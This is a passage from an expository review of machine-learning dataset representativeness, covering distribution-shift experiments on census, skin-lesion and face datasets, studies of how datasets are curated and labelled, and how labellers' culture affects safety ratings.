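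But 46.95% is well above 33.3%, and slightly above what people achieved in Liu and He's study. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 66.91%. Some of that gap may come from resolution. In a separate test, such a classifier distinguished original images from artificially sharpened copies with 77% accuracy, while clustering could not tell them apart. This supports the claim that clustering is less sensitive to resolution. But clustering can also miss real differences in content, because it finds the largest divisions among images, whatever causes them. For example, if two collections of street photographs were each half by day and half by night, and only one included wheelchair users, two clusters would probably separate day from night, and the collections would appear identical.

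Saleknia and Sabokrou checked for finer differences by using up to ten clusters. Their score for how well clusters match collections stayed at around 6 or 7 out of 100, which they took as evidence that no finer differences existed. However, the score divides the information that clusters provide about collections by a quantity that grows with the number of clusters. If the clusters were about equally large, going from three to ten raised that information by roughly 70%, so using more clusters did reveal more about which collection an image came from.

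They acknowledge that DINOv2 may miss specialised subjects that were rare in its training images, and that medical imaging may not yet have an equally good model. The written descriptions in Zeng and colleagues' study are separate evidence that the collections differ in content. Image resolution could affect the descriptions a little, if the AI model describes small images in less detail, but it is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 64% to 66%. Together, the studies suggest that the three collections differ noticeably in content, but that the 84.7% accuracy is a poor measure of how much.

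Resolution may still matter to a developer, because the deployment context includes equipment. If the clinic's camera produces smaller images than the hospital's, the difference could cause errors, and a method designed to ignore resolution would miss it. The better test is to resize the hospital's images to match the clinic's and check whether the model's predictions change.

### When the reference sample is skewed

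All these comparisons can mislead if the reference sample is unrepresentative. Suppose 25% of the clinic's patients are 65 or older, but the clinic samples only patients who book online, of whom 10% are in that age group. A hospital dataset with 10% older patients would pass, and one with the correct 25% would fail. A larger sample taken the same way would not help, as with the data company's records from the rural district. If both the dataset and the reference sample leave out people who never see a doctor, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

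Torralba and Efros decided that they could not measure bias against the visual world itself, because any sample of it would be another dataset, which "could also be biased". The clinic has an easier task because its patients are on a list. It can draw its reference sample at random from a full year of appointments and check the sample against the register. If the model is also meant for people who have never made an appointment, the clinic will have to sample them from another source.

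## Experiments that train in one place and test in another

A developer who has labelled cases from both the hospital and the clinic can train a model on the hospital cases (the source), try it on the clinic cases (the target) and count the mistakes. This is a more direct test than comparing the inputs from the two places. In such a transfer experiment, the model always predicts the same outcome from the same features, and only the origin of the data changes.

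Testing the model on hospital cases left out of its training also helps, because it shows how much accuracy the model loses when it moves to the clinic. Training a second model on some of the clinic's cases shows how much of that loss better data could recover. Without the second model, a change in accuracy can mislead. In the blood-marker example, the rule "nobody is ill" is right for 90.4% of the hospital's patients and 96.4% of the clinic's, because illness is rarer at the clinic. The rule is more accurate at the clinic even though it finds no ill patients in either place.

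Researchers often measure differences between groups as well. Demographic parity means a model predicts an outcome, such as a high income, equally often for each group, regardless of what people actually earn. Equal opportunity means it correctly identifies the same share of each group's actual high earners. A model can meet either standard in the place where it was trained and fail it in the place where it is tested.

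### The income cut-off in the Adult dataset

For years, fairness research relied heavily on UCI Adult, a set of 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The dataset's documentation mentioned only a "1994 Census database", so Ding and colleagues had to work out which survey it was. They compared Adult's 15 columns with more than 400 variables in the Current Population Survey, found exact matches for 13, and rebuilt the dataset with 49,531 records. Their version gives each person's actual income, not just whether it was above $50,000.

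In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted an income below $50,000 for everyone would be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women. A standard model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Its accuracy for the two groups was high mainly because few of their members earned more than $50,000, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that it worked especially well for them.

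Ding and colleagues then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and retrained the models each time. The differences between groups changed considerably, and so did the results of three common methods for reducing them. With a cut-off near $25,000, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. Estimates from Adult of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer could therefore have been different with another cut-off. In terms of the five claims, this is a problem with the label. A developer whose model will decide who qualifies for a modest loan learns little from testing how well it identifies the top quarter of earners.

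### One task in fifty states

To replace the Adult dataset, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year and is required by law. The tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, has moved in the past year, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

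For the income task, the researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49. Its accuracy varied substantially between states, as did the racial gap in how often it predicted a high income. Both could rise or fall. The researchers then adjusted the model's decision thresholds to meet demographic parity in the training state, but the adjusted model could still violate parity in other states.

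Even for models trained and tested in the same state, the effect of a fairness method depended on the state. Adjusting the thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A developer who has shown that a model is fair in one state therefore has little evidence that it is fair in another, even if both states use the same survey questions.

Differences between years were smaller. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its differences between groups hardly changed. Those were years of steady economic growth, so the result may not apply to a recession.

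Ding and colleagues called the transfers between states unpredictable, meaning they found no pattern, and did not try to separate the causes. A model could have done badly in a state because the people there differed from those in its training data, or because similar people had different incomes there. These causes call for different remedies, so a developer needs to tell them apart.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy between causes

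Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method for this. Since an input must occur in both places before anyone can compare its outcomes, the method defines a shared population, in which an input is common only if it is reasonably common in both:

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is how common input *x* is at the source and *q*(*x*) is how common it is at the target. Nobody has to collect data from this population. The researchers train a classifier to tell source records from target records, and then give more weight to the records whose origin it finds hard to guess. (Calculating the weights this way assumes equal numbers of records from each place, but the method can correct for unequal numbers.) They measure the model's error four times, changing one thing at each step.

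Suppose a second rural clinic uses the hospital's rule that a raised marker means illness. The risks are the same as at the first clinic, but half the patients have a raised marker.

| Mix of patients | Source of the outcomes | Share with a raised marker | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hospital | 20% | 13.6% |
| Shared | Hospital | 31.7% | 20.4% |
| Shared | Clinic | 31.7% | 29.9% |
| Clinic | Clinic | 50% | 46.0% |

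The rule's error rises by 32.4 percentage points. Of these, 6.8 occur because patients with raised markers, who were already hard to classify in the city, are more common in the shared population. The relationship shift adds 9.5 points. The remaining 16.1 occur because raised markers are even more common at the clinic.

The 71% of the loss attributed to the mix of patients includes some of the effect of the relationship shift, because the method calculates the last part with the clinic's outcomes. If a raised marker carried the same risk at the clinic as in the city, the error would have risen by only 17.4 points, which would make the relationship shift responsible for 15 points instead of 9.5. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two parts due to inputs is somewhat arbitrary, but they report that other definitions of the shared population led to similar conclusions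 in practice.

They tried the method on a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people who looked identical in the data could have different chances of having a job depending on their state. The method correctly attributed a substantial part of the loss in accuracy to relationship shift. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

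The West Virginia data were thus missing a column, and training the better model required no new people from Maryland. A developer could easily have paid for a new survey by mistake. But the researchers knew which column to restore because they had removed it. At the rural clinic, someone would have to suspect the local infection and have a way to test for it. The method also requires labelled cases from the target, though fewer than training a new model would.

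In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a network to classify land use in satellite images, using training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. They tested a technique that makes the network's internal features look alike for the training and target images. Compared with ordinary training, the technique reduced the loss due to input shift but increased the loss due to relationship shift, and the model was no more accurate on the target images. Making two datasets hard to tell apart is therefore not enough to make one suitable for the other.

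An average loss of accuracy can also hide a larger loss in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first searches for subgroups whose accuracy has fallen by an unacceptable amount, then looks for the changes in particular variables that explain each fall. In tests on real data, the subgroups were easy to describe, and corrections aimed at them reduced the loss of accuracy.

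### Which kind of shift does the most damage?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method to five datasets about incomes, health insurance, house moves, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. The table shows the seven cases they examined most closely.

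| Task | Source | Target | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to relationship shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
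| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| High income | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last case by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural examples in which input shift dominated. Among the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points, relationship shift caused most of the loss in 80% according to one passage of the paper, or 87.2% according to another. The latest revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), expanded the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Relationship shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

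This is a problem for anyone who compares only the inputs. But the 2023 percentages describe only large losses, and many of the pairs came from the same census survey. The percentages also depend on which features the data includes, as the Maryland case shows. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason relationship shifts are so common in tables of records. They expect fewer of these shifts in photographs or text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to determine the answer.

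Relationship shift also makes it harder to choose a model. Across models, accuracy at the source explained 84% of the variation in accuracy at the target for the shift from younger to older Californians, but only 19% for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. A developer who picks the model with the best accuracy at the source could easily pick a poor one for the target. In the Puerto Rican case, using labelled local data to choose between configurations led to much better results.

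Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different conclusion about why models lose accuracy. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from health care, education, finance and politics. Models lost more accuracy on tasks where the outcome's frequency differed more between source and target, with a correlation of 0.71. The size of the relationship shift was not clearly related to the loss. In an exploratory analysis, they suggested that input shift might explain much of the remaining loss.

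The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Label shift usually comes with relationship shift, so one study may classify as relationship shift what the other counts as a change in outcome frequency. The cases also differ. Many of Gardner and colleagues' tasks involve a move between types of people or institutions, such as patients with different insurance, and their three regional tasks had losses of only 1 to 3 points. Also, 15 tasks are not many for a correlation, especially when the four with the largest changes in outcome frequency stand apart from the rest.

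Neither study found a training method that reliably solves the problem. The special methods that Gardner and colleagues tested narrowed the performance gap between source and target mostly by doing worse at the source. A developer with a small budget for labels at the target could start by estimating how common the outcome is there, since this takes few labels and can reveal a serious mismatch.

### When more data help

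Adding data works best when the developer knows what is missing. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or younger, and it was 66% accurate in the general population. A new model trained on people of all ages reached 73%. In a second version, the training data included every age but had too many young people, and accuracy was 69%. The researchers raised it to 80% without new data by weighting the existing records to match the general population.

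Liu and colleagues tried something similar with the income model from California. They searched for the people in Puerto Rico whose incomes least followed the Californian pattern, and found them among college graduates in business and education. Adding 250 people from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 from the whole of Puerto Rico. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it suggests that a clinic that can afford only a few diagnoses should not necessarily spread them evenly across its patients.

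They also guessed that language might matter, since Spanish predominates in Puerto Rico, and added a column for how well each person speaks English. With this column in the Californian training data, all 22 kinds of model became substantially more accurate in Puerto Rico, but it made no significant difference in South Dakota.

In other cases, more data made no difference or were associated with worse results. Ding and colleagues compared a single national income model with separate models for each state. The national model had far more training data than any state model, but it was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the state models together. It also had a slightly larger gap between the shares of White and Black people it predicted to have high incomes, at 17.7 percentage points compared with 16.9. The task's ten features don't include the person's state, so the national model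 had to learn one average pattern for places with different wages. A developer who combines records from several hospitals could have the same problem, and recording which hospital each patient came from may help.

Ding and colleagues also compared their rebuilt Adult data with about 1.6 million records from 2018. The model trained on the 1994 data identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a difference of 11.5 points. The model trained on the much larger 2018 dataset identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a difference of 14.8 points. They concluded that larger datasets and the passage of time do not necessarily reduce disparities.

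The comparison is weaker than it seems, because both models used the same cut-off of $50,000. About 37% of people in the 2018 data earned more than that, compared with roughly 24% in the 1994 data. The experiments with Adult had shown that moving the cut-off alone can change the difference between groups. A fairer comparison would have put the cut-off at the same income percentile in both years.

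Their theoretical argument is more convincing. A person's age, schooling and occupation do not fully determine income, so even the best possible model will be wrong about some people. More data cannot remove those errors, which may be more common in some groups than in others. Recognising things in photographs is different, because the picture usually contains enough information to identify them. Ding and colleagues cite IBM, which collected more varied photographs after researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems often failed on women with darker skin. By the company's account, its retrained system made a tenth as many errors on this group.

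Changing the group shares in the training data can also change what a test for discrimination finds. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) separately varied the group shares and the labels of each group in 12 datasets. They ran three programs that search for cases where changing only a trait such as a person's sex or race changes the prediction. The programs' results generally differed significantly between settings. This is a reason to repeat such tests whenever the training data change, though the study did not examine how the models would perform in a new place.

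### Do balanced data give equal results across skin tones?

The skin-cancer study by Morales-Forero and colleagues, who tested their models in Bogotá, does not answer this question because its training data were roughly proportional by skin tone, not balanced. The researchers balanced malignant against benign lesions instead. They recommend adding more real images of darker skin but did not test whether this would help.

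Most of the striking gap in the results comes from the test set. The published rates for one network, ResNet-50, imply the following counts.

| Lesions in the Bogotá test | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant and flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Benign | 28 | 39 |
| Benign but flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Share of flagged lesions that were malignant | 90% | 48% |

Nearly three quarters of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, but only a third of those on darker skin. If the network had made mistakes at the same rates on both, 60% of the flagged lesions on darker skin would have been malignant. The different mix of lesions therefore accounts for about 30 points of the 41-point gap between the groups. Another network, VGG-16, flagged every benign lesion on darker skin and 25 of the 28 on lighter skin, so it was nearly useless for both. Yet 76% of the lesions it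 flagged on lighter skin were malignant, against 32% on darker skin, mostly because the two groups had different shares of malignant lesions.

The low percentage reflects false alarms, in which the networks mistake harmless lesions on darker skin for cancers. The paper's introduction instead interprets the gap as a danger that the networks will miss cancers on darker skin. One of the five networks, MobileNet-V2, caught a slightly larger share of malignant lesions on darker skin than on lighter skin. The study included only 19 malignant lesions on darker skin, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction.

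There is better evidence that the change of place reduced accuracy overall. ResNet-50 detected 99% of malignant lesions in test images from its original collection and 87% in images from Bogotá. The two sets of images may differ in equipment, stage of disease or how doctors made the diagnosis, and the effects of these differences can't be separated in this experiment.

Defining the groups is also difficult. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that, on two datasets, measures of fairness depended on how the researchers divided skin colours into categories. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) used the individual typology angle, a colour measurement that is higher for lighter skin. Even within the lightest category, accuracy fell at angles with few training images,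 which a table with one row per skin type would hide. However, the rarest images in that category had angles above 90 degrees, which are unusual for skin and could result from odd lighting, so a shortage of examples may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

*CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, gave up sorting its test images by this angle. Images in the "dark" category were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesions themselves, not the patients' skin, so accuracy for that category would have been a poor measure of fairness across skin tones. To test for skin-tone bias, a developer therefore needs someone to record the patient's skin type when taking the photograph.

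### Faults that the source and target share

The results of a transfer experiment apply to the target context only to the extent that the target data represent it. The Bogotá images were not a random sample of patients, and 98 of the 165 showed malignant lesions, a far higher share than one would expect in routine screening. The share of cancers caught might carry over to a local clinic if its patients have similar lesions, but the share of alarms that are correct probably would not.

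The census experiments have a different weakness, because their sources and targets are unusually alike. People in California and Puerto Rico answered the same survey, and the Census Bureau processed their answers the same way. Two hospitals may use different machines and define an illness differently, so a method that produces models that work well across states in these experiments could still produce one that fails when it is trained at one hospital and used at another.

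A model that does well in several places may still do poorly in the next, so researchers have tried to predict its accuracy there from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods for images, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. The methods worked on artificially damaged pictures, which researchers commonly use to test them, but worked poorly on the more varied differences that occur naturally.

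Errors in the labels are the hardest to detect, because they can make the result look better than it is. Suppose a model learns to predict arrests in one city, and researchers test it on arrest records from another. If police in both cities are quicker to arrest members of the same group, the model will score well by predicting those arrests. Testing it in more cities with the same pattern would make the researchers more confident in a wrong answer. To discover the error, they would need a measure of crime that does not depend on arrests, or someone who knows how the police made the arrests.

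## Studies of how datasets are made and labelled

Faults like the one in the arrest records are easier to find if someone knows how the data came about. Researchers investigate this by interviewing the people who build datasets, tracing the histories of well-known ones, following the workers who label them, and giving the same examples to labellers from different backgrounds. Much of this work supports an argument with three premises:

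1. Someone decides what a dataset records, which categories it uses and who labels the examples.
2. These decisions reflect a particular time, place and purpose.
3. A test of representativeness uses the same categories as the dataset.

A dataset can match records from the place where a model is used and still misdescribe the people there. Suppose a model is trained on a city hospital's records and used at a rural clinic, and both places use an admission form that lists patients as employed, unemployed or retired. Many of the clinic's patients work without pay on a family farm, and the clerk enters them as unemployed. If 10% of patients are recorded as unemployed in both places, the records match, but the word covers people who live and work quite differently.

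People decide what a dataset records, and time and place can influence those decisions. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) describes a study of European countries' records on migrants. Some countries recorded education and marital status in more detail than others, and the categories reflected how each country saw the people it was registering.

The premise about tests is true of any table of group shares. It is less true of classifier tests that compare whole images, since these need no categories. But even those tests can compare only what someone recorded, and they do not check what a label means. The argument also shows only that a dataset *can* mislead. Showing how often this happens and how much it matters requires evidence.

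### Race in four face datasets

Researchers use four collections of face photographs, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, to check whether face-analysis software works equally well across races. All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a network on each collection to predict the race its annotators had assigned, then tested it on the other three. The BFW network's predictions matched the labels on 90% of held-back BFW photographs but only 64% of FairFace photographs. BFW's 20,000 photographs show just 800 people, which may explain part of the drop. Average accuracy on the other collections ranged from 72% to 81%, so the four collections label race in broadly similar ways.

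Khan and Fu then gathered photographs of 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the four networks' race classifications agreed for each group. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
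| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

A dataset could have the right share of "Black" faces and still include hardly anyone who looks Ethiopian. A company that counted faces by race before selling its software in Addis Ababa would learn little about how well the dataset covered its customers.

Khan and Fu think the annotators of different collections followed conflicting rules. To test this, they split each collection into three parts and trained a network on each part. For every collection except LAOFIW, the three networks agreed with one another more than the four original networks did. However, this could also happen if the collections contain different kinds of people, because networks trained on similar faces may classify an unfamiliar face the same way. Either explanation is a problem for someone who relies on the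 category names. The experiment did not measure how many face recognition errors result from this.

### Caste, borrowed phones and motorbikes

Caste is an inherited, ranked social identity and a major basis of discrimination in India, but a fairness test designed around American categories omits it. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 experts who work with marginalised Indian communities, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and policy. They combined the interviews with news reports, policy documents and earlier research.

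They found that a proxy that works in one country may not work in another. In Western cities with a history of segregation, a postal code can indicate a person's race. Many Indian postal codes contain both slums and expensive houses, so a postal code there is much less informative. Proxies can also change meaning within India. One interviewee said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. For a lender's model, this difference would be a relationship shift.

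Other findings show that a record does not always describe the person it names. Women often borrow phones, so an app's data on one "user" may come from several people. In door-to-door surveys, male heads of household sometimes answer for women, and the interviewers record the answers as the women's own. The survey data could then pass a check that half the respondents are female, even though men gave some of the women's answers. Another interviewee had studied women who took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. These women's repayments are recorded as the men's.

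Recording caste in a dataset helps, but someone has to choose the categories. *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only* (2019), a study of matrimonial profiles, matched its profiles to 352 castes and then merged these into a few broad groups. It could not measure precisely how far the profiles differed from the population, because estimates of caste shares were contentious and the government had not released the caste results of a 2011 census. *FairI Tales* (2025), a test of bias in language models for India, uses 24 castes, 12 religions and 30 regional identities, as well as tribes. These categories fit Indian society far better than a list of American races would, but the test still omits castes outside the 24.

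Local data can also fail to represent the local population. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a face-recognition service, used by police in eight Indian states, whose makers tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western system on photographs of Indian film stars. The stars were overwhelmingly light-skinned and able-bodied, a problem that comparing the data by nationality would not have revealed.

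### What blocks people who try to build fair datasets

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness as a goal. Lack of money affected every stage of the work. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still had trouble finding them. Another found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but few from the Middle East or Africa. Someone who wanted to cover more languages settled for Spanish and Arabic because the others had no training data.

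Some obstacles make it harder to prove that a dataset is suitable, even when it is. Companies that supply labellers may refuse to reveal who they are, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask about certain personal attributes, so curators can't check whether the labellers resemble the people the model will affect. One curator who had built a geographically varied dataset had no fair dataset to compare it with, and described the result as "arguing in circles". Quality filters can remove African American vernacular as if it were bad English, which makes the dataset less varied while it appears cleaner. Some curators store only web addresses to avoid breaking copyright law, and a balanced dataset can become unbalanced as the links break.

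*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between AI responses in five countries. The researchers gave a recruitment company target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity, based where possible on who uses generative AI in each country. The final sample was more varied than the usual English-language data, but it still differed significantly from the targets, so a developer who reported only the recruitment plan would have given a false picture of the sample.

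Many practitioners do not seem to try to make their datasets diverse. *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) surveyed 47 people who work with language data. Nine described efforts to do so, 21 mentioned difficulty finding diverse data, and 17 said that demographics and cultural nuances did not apply to their role. The paper interprets the other 30 responses as a sign that a growing number of practitioners recognise the issue, but a single survey cannot show whether that number is growing.

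### The history of ImageNet

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) brings together several studies of the making of ImageNet, an image collection that helped start the current era of machine learning. ImageNet's creators retrieved candidate images and asked crowdworkers whether a named object was visible in each. Every image could have only one label, so a photograph of several things might be labelled for something in the background. Workers also only had to confirm a suggested label, which made it easy to approve unsuitable images.

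In 2019 another team followed ImageNet's documented procedure to build a new version from images of the same period. The new dataset had different statistical properties, mostly because of how the team combined the workers' answers. Changing how many workers had to agree on a label produced very different datasets. Most users would not think to ask about this threshold, and they could not discover it by comparing the number of images in each category.

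ImageNet also had categories for people. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found offensive labels, including racial slurs, on millions of its images, and its maintainers later removed a large part of the dataset. A similar audit led the maintainers of TinyImages, another well-known collection, to withdraw it completely. Better sampling would not have helped, because the labels would still be offensive if they were applied to a balanced set of people.

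Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bringing the People Back In* that such decisions can go unnoticed for years because, once a dataset becomes a standard tool, researchers stop asking how it came about and treat it as neutral. The income cut-off in the Adult dataset, which hundreds of fairness papers inherited, is a good example. Denton and colleagues propose studying how creators justify their datasets, how the datasets came to exist, why some become authoritative and how people collect and label data today, but they don't report results. Histories of this kind also tend to focus on famous datasets with known problems, so we can't learn from them how common such problems are.

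### Who labels, and who writes the instructions

According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and AI practitioners generally write the categories and instructions, which labellers are expected to treat as correct. The people who write them are often far from the labellers. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux and Tighanimine (2025) found data work in 43 of 55 African countries and identified 17 major firms, whose clients are mostly North American and European. The workers have short-term contracts and suffer psychological stress and economic instability.

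Labelling by local people is a common kind of evidence that a dataset suits an African country, but it is weaker if a client in Europe wrote the definitions, because the labels may then mainly record how well the workers applied those definitions. Workers on short contracts also have little reason to tell the client that a category makes no sense locally. The developer would have to show that labellers could question the instructions, or at least that someone from the country had reviewed them.

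Finding out who labelled a dataset is often hard. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveyed how AI companies describe the human feedback that shapes their models. The labellers of an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic were all based in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. For the later models Claude 3 and Claude 4, the survey quotes only a general statement that Anthropic works with platforms that manage data workers, along with a description of the workers' tasks. Academic datasets may be documented in more detail but labelled by a narrower group. Seventeen people labelled *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in six languages. All were staff or students, and eight were taking a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence.

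### How far can interviews and fieldwork go?

This kind of evidence comes from small samples that may be unusual. Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people, of whom 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not meet the criteria. Of the 30 they interviewed, 23 worked at universities and 19 were in North America, but only one was in West Africa and one in South Asia. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), researchers held ten focus groups of at most four people each. Such studies cannot establish, for example, what share of recruitment companies conceal their labellers' backgrounds.

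Qualitative researchers have several ways to address the limits of interview studies. Zhao and colleagues stopped recruiting at "saturation", when further interviews added no new themes. This rule is reasonable, but it only covers the kinds of people they interviewed, and interviews with thirty more curators in South Asia might well reveal new problems. The Egyptian researchers also monitored data workers' groups on WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram as a second source.

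Interviews can reveal problems that nobody had thought to count. A few reliable reports of women borrowing phones are enough to refute the assumption that each account belongs to one person. Those reports can't show whether 2% or 40% of accounts are affected, so someone should then measure the proportion. At the rural clinic, two nurses might mention the local infection in conversation, and a few dozen laboratory tests could show how often it raises the blood marker.

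A second objection is that these studies do not measure any effect on a model. A labeller might misunderstand the instructions without changing the model's predictions. This objection is fair when the interviews and histories are used as evidence about errors. They are still evidence about what the labels mean, which matters because a model can score well by predicting the wrong thing, such as the cost of care instead of illness.

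### Do labels depend on who assigns them?

Experiments can measure at least part of the process. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for datasets in which people had rated whether text or images were safe, offensive or harmful. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets reported both the labellers' demographics and where they came from. The researchers assigned labellers to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, and fitted a model of this form to each dataset:

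rating = average + labeller's strictness + item's severity + demographic effects + cultural effect + noise.

Adding the cultural effect to a model that already had age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the unexplained variation between labellers by an average of 4.6%. Half of that average comes from one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. The average for the other seven was about 2.7%. In CulturalFrames, labellers from different cultures rated different items, so it is harder to separate the effect of culture from that of the items. People within the same cultural zone still differ a great deal.

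Groups of labellers can differ little on average but greatly on particular items. All five labellers from more traditional countries found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from mostly secular countries did. From these votes, the researchers' method estimates a 98% chance that most people in the traditional group would find the comment harmful and a 0.2% chance that most in the secular group would. The method flags an item if one group probably finds it harmful and the others probably don't. It flagged about 10% of items in most datasets, or about 3% with a stricter threshold.

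Some of the 10% is probably due to chance. If half the people in each of two cultures would call an item unsafe, and three people from each culture rate it, the method would still flag about 22% of such items. Most real items are less evenly divided, but randomly shuffling the labellers between groups would show how many flags to expect without any cultural difference.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, are more sceptical about broad categories of people. They analysed four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive text, and included up to 5,264 possible effects in a single model that discards small or uncertain ones. In the two datasets they analysed in full, labellers' characteristics had reliable effects only in combination with each other or with features of the text. For example, hateful words affected the ratings of older labellers more than those of younger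 ones, and the effect of age depended on political ideology.

Researchers split the labellers of one dataset, D3CODE, into two equal groups with similar backgrounds that had rated the same items. Only about half of the effects found in one group also appeared in the other. A new panel with the same mix of ages and countries may therefore produce labels that follow somewhat different patterns. Part of the mismatch is likely due to chance, since a real effect close to the cut-off for counting as an effect can pass in one group and fail in the other.

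The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. D3CODE is also one of the eight datasets in Saakyan and colleagues' study, where culture clearly improved the predictions. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether cultural zones help when taken together. Maurer and colleagues searched thousands of specific effects for those large and certain enough to keep, and several that they kept in D3CODE involved labellers from Egypt or China in combination with another factor. Both results suggest that knowing which items a group is likely to see differently is more useful than setting a quota for each group.

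The difference between outsiders' and group members' ratings can also change direction from group to group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), labellers rated remarks about their own group and about others. Outsiders gave remarks about Asian people lower toxicity ratings than Asian labellers did. They gave remarks about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women higher ratings than members of those groups did, so no single correction for outsider bias could fix both differences.

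Analysts also have to choose what to compare a group with. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that toxicity scores tracked severity least closely among people who consider religion important, while people aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive to it. Severity here means the crowd's collective judgement, so a group with its own standards may appear insensitive to harm when it only disagrees with the majority.

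If suitable labellers are hard to find, a developer might ask an AI model to imitate them. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four fairly small models. On the dataset with ratings from all four of their broad cultural groups, the models did not consistently do better than labelling every item unsafe. The researchers had more success training models to pick out items on which cultures disagree, so that people could label those first. Stronger models now exist and may imitate labellers better, but a developer would need labels from people in each culture to check.

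### Resembling people or giving them a say

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, distinguish two ways an evaluation can "represent" people. In the first, the test dataset resembles the people a model will affect, so that it reveals errors that would harm them. In the second, those people have power over the evaluation, as citizens are supposed to have over their representatives in parliament.

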